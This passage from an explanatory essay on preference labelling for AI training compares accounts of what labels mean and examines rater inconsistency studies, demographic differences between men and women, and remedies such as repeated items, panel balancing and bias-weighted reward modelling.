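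Two invented examples show where the accounts differ. In the first, a model gives two spoken answers about the maximum dose of a painkiller, a correct one in a flat voice and a wrong one in a pleasant female voice. Men choose the wrong answer more often than women do. In the second, labellers say whether a joke about women is offensive, and women say yes more often than men do. The table shows how each account would treat these differences between the sexes.

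| Account | Which dose is correct? | Is the joke offensive? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | An error, if the designers want the correct dose | An error by whoever departs from the designers' view |
| Evidence about a fact | An error | An error by someone, if the question is what harm the joke does |
| Evidence about a community | Doesn't apply, because opinion can't change the dose | A finding about what men and women think |
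| Authority | An error, because a vote can't change the dose | A disagreement to settle by a fair procedure |

The accounts agree about the dose, but they would disagree about which voice the assistant should have. Coyne leaves style mainly to the designers because the product is theirs. On the extension account, a man who picks the voice he likes is wrong if the designers would have picked another. But if the designers want evidence of customers' tastes, his liking for the voice is what they need to know.

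On the evidence account, who should label the joke depends on what the labels are evidence of. Designers need men and women in roughly their share of the population if they want to learn what the community finds offensive, but people who might notice different harms if they want to learn what harm the joke does. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. On this view, women may notice a harm that men miss, so their labels could be better evidence of harm even if women are outnumbered.

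Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men find the joke offensive. On a panel that is 80% men, 28% of labellers call it offensive, and on a panel with equal numbers of men and women, 40% do. A majority vote gives "not offensive" both times, although most women find the joke offensive. Coyne therefore recommends recording the share of labellers on each side when the aim is to learn about a community's views. A majority vote is easier to defend for facts such as the dose, where low agreement is a warning sign because it suggests that some labellers are mistaken. Low agreement about the joke is not necessarily a warning sign.

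Selecting labellers can remove a view before anyone counts the labels. Suppose the designers find none of a set of such jokes offensive, while the typical woman objects to 60% of them and the typical man to 20%. The man then agrees with the designers on 80% of the jokes and the woman on 40%. If the designers only accepted candidates who agreed with them on at least 75% of these jokes, they would keep him and reject her. Coyne doesn't object to such screening if the designers openly want copies of their own judgment. But if they present the result as the public's view, they appear to share responsibility with the public for a decision they made themselves.

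Coyne advises splitting labelling into separate questions and choosing the account that suits each one. The wording also affects the labellers' role. Labellers extend the designers' judgment when asked "Which best fits company policy?", provide evidence when asked "Would most people find this offensive?", and are invited to use authority when asked "Should the system be unable to produce this?" Men and women could agree on what the policy is but disagree on what it should be, so a difference between the sexes may appear under one wording and not another.

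The scheme doesn't decide every case. A company might call the joke a matter of style, which favours relying on its own judgment, while its critics call it a matter of offence, which favours relying on the community's. Coyne offers further considerations, but they conflict. Leaving the decision to designers makes clear who is responsible, but gives a few people power over a widely used system.

### Labels that may not record a preference

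All three accounts assume that a label expresses some judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. People also answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

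The researchers sort labels into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the labeller forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so different wording may change it. A measurement artifact results from a fault in the task, such as a confusing scale. A genuine preference is a fairly stable view.

One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, the counts don't show how common non-attitudes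 are. Context may explain some of the changes, since the same offer of help may have looked better next to poor replies than next to good ones.

To study judgments of harm, they used the *PluriHarms* dataset, which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had collected from 100 people. Each person scored 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to nearly the same request in different words.

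Since raters never scored the same request twice, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the themes that all three assigned. For each rater *a* and each theme *t* in which that person had scored at least five requests, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s scores}}.$$

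The random sets are as large as the theme. A ratio near 0 means a rater gave similar scores throughout the theme, and a ratio near 1 means the scores within the theme varied as much as the rater's scores in general. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. When the researchers split the raters at the median ratio, the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Across all raters, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with average harm score.

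The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Li and colleagues generated requests at 11 levels, from benign to clearly dangerous. A careful rater might score five requests about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of danger, while another scores all five at 90. If both raters' scores vary widely elsewhere, the careful rater could have a ratio near 1, while the other would have a ratio of 0. The "inconsistent" raters may include people who distinguish mild requests from dangerous ones, which could also explain why the "inconsistent" group gives lower scores on average.

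According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests, but the appendix suggests a lower figure. In the simulation described there, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 requests, or 11.3% of 150. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but the 11 changes came from keeping the inconsistent raters. Unless the simulation left out some requests, filtering changed about 11% of labels.

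Dropping half the raters at random would also change some labels, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests. If the share of raters calling a request harmful ranged evenly from 10% to 90%, dropping a random half would change about seven labels. So inconsistency probably accounts for some of the 17 changes but not all. We also can't tell from a changed label which version was right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering produces a better reward model.

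### Mistaking inconsistency for a difference between the sexes

Random answers can create a gap between groups that hold the same views. Suppose 90% of men and 90% of women prefer reply A when they think about it, but women guess on 10% of pairs and men on 30%, perhaps because the men had longer shifts. Women then choose A 86% of the time and men 78%. A developer might mistake the 8-point gap for a difference in taste.

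Guessing of this kind pulls a group's choices towards 50%, so it can't make two groups with the same views favour opposite replies. It can also make a real disagreement look smaller. If 80% of men and 20% of women prefer A but everyone guesses half the time, the measured gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30.

Absolute scores are easier to misread. In PluriHarms, men tended to give lower harm scores than women, and raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as inconsistent tended to give lower scores than other raters. Inconsistency doesn't seem to explain the men's lower scores, though. After adjustment for other traits, women's inconsistency ratios were 0.044 higher than men's (95% interval about −0.003 to 0.091), so if inconsistency lowers harm scores, it would have narrowed the gap between men and women in this dataset. Neither sex nor any other trait tested predicted inconsistency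 well.

Asking the same raters again would help separate disagreement from guessing, because raters should repeat their views but not their guesses. But they can also repeat errors. For example, a man who is always swayed by a pleasant voice will keep choosing the wrong dose if that voice recommends it.

Men and women may also understand the question differently. If some labellers take "offensive" to mean "offensive to me" and others take it to mean "likely to offend many people", they can disagree about the joke even though each gives the same answer every time. If more men than women read it the first way, the result looks like a difference in values, but the way to fix it is to rewrite the question. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that asking the same question again can't detect this. They suggest interviewing labellers and testing whether particular questions work differently for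 different groups.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiding an irrelevant cue removes both the shared bias and the interaction that depend on it. In the painkiller example, labellers could judge the dose from a transcript and judge the voice separately. Developers would have to pay for more labels and decide how much a pleasant voice should make up for a mistake. Coyne points out that a single overall score already contains such a weighting, even if nobody chose it. Hiding a cue can also remove useful information, such as a hesitant tone that signals uncertainty. Hiding doesn't work for the joke, because labellers can't judge the joke without knowing what it is about.

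Balancing the panel by sex, as in the earlier example, cancels the interaction but leaves the bias that men and women share. It also doesn't balance the panel by age or politics, and recruiting for every combination of traits soon becomes expensive.

Representation doesn't guarantee influence either. A group that makes up 2% of the population has two seats on a representative panel of 100, and two votes rarely change a majority result. Coyne calls the wrongful loss of such views majoritarian collapse. Giving the group more seats helps preserve its view, but the panel's result then no longer estimates what the population thinks.

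Developers can include the traits of both rater and target in a statistical model to estimate the shared bias and the interaction separately, instead of letting biases cancel out. They can then remove men's preference for the pleasant voice when the question is about the dose, and report men's and women's views side by side when it is about the joke. Developers have to decide which of these to do, because the model only estimates the differences.

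This approach needs personal information about labellers and many labels for each item. Even in PluriHarms, where everyone scored every request, raters' demographic and psychological traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, while features of the requests explained 27%. Interactions between raters' traits and request features were statistically significant but small. Such effects are much harder to estimate from the usual single label per pair. A prediction of what "women" think also leaves out the many women who disagree.

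Some training methods protect minorities by giving more weight to groups whose preferences the model fits worst. But a group whose raters often guess is also hard to fit. Unless developers check that a group's ratings are consistent, these methods could give the most weight to noise.

Repeating items addresses guessing but leaves consistent biases in place. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, at least 20 items apart, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a $5,000 project, 5% repetition would add about $250. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one.

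Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of a labeller's consistency. If a labeller agrees with their own earlier choices 80% of the time, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 98%, so a strict cutoff would reject some reliable people by chance. Filtering can also remove people who share a view. In PluriHarms, it would remove many of the raters who saw less harm in the requests, and some of them may have held that view sincerely.

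Developers can also keep every label but give less weight to those that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A-r_B)\big),\qquad \beta=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big).$$

Here *D* is a language model's estimate of the probability that the labeller's choice reflects a bias, θ is the value of *D* at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply β falls. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with *D* = 0.8 gets 0.05. When two replies start with equal scores, each label shifts the gap between the scores in proportion to its β. Three labels with *D* = 0.8 have a combined β of about 0.14, so one label with *D* = 0.2 that favours the other reply outweighs them.

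The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to bring out 29 cognitive biases, such as relying too heavily on the first number heard. They simulated labellers who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these labels with β fixed at 1 answered 1.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.6% when β varied. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% correctly.

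In principle, this method can reduce both shared bias and interaction, but only if the judging model can detect the bias. Horter and colleagues found almost no improvement for the four types of bias that the judge identified less than 55% of the time. The judge's task was also easier than it would be with real labels, because each question paired an answer chosen to be correct with one chosen to be biased. When a rater prefers a spoken answer, the label doesn't show whether they liked the voice or believed the content.

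Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a model decide which human choices count as real preferences. They left out questions about stereotyping because they regard it as a social bias, not a cognitive one, so they haven't tested the method on anything like the joke about women. If the judging model wrongly classified women's objections as a bias, one man's label could outweigh those of three women.
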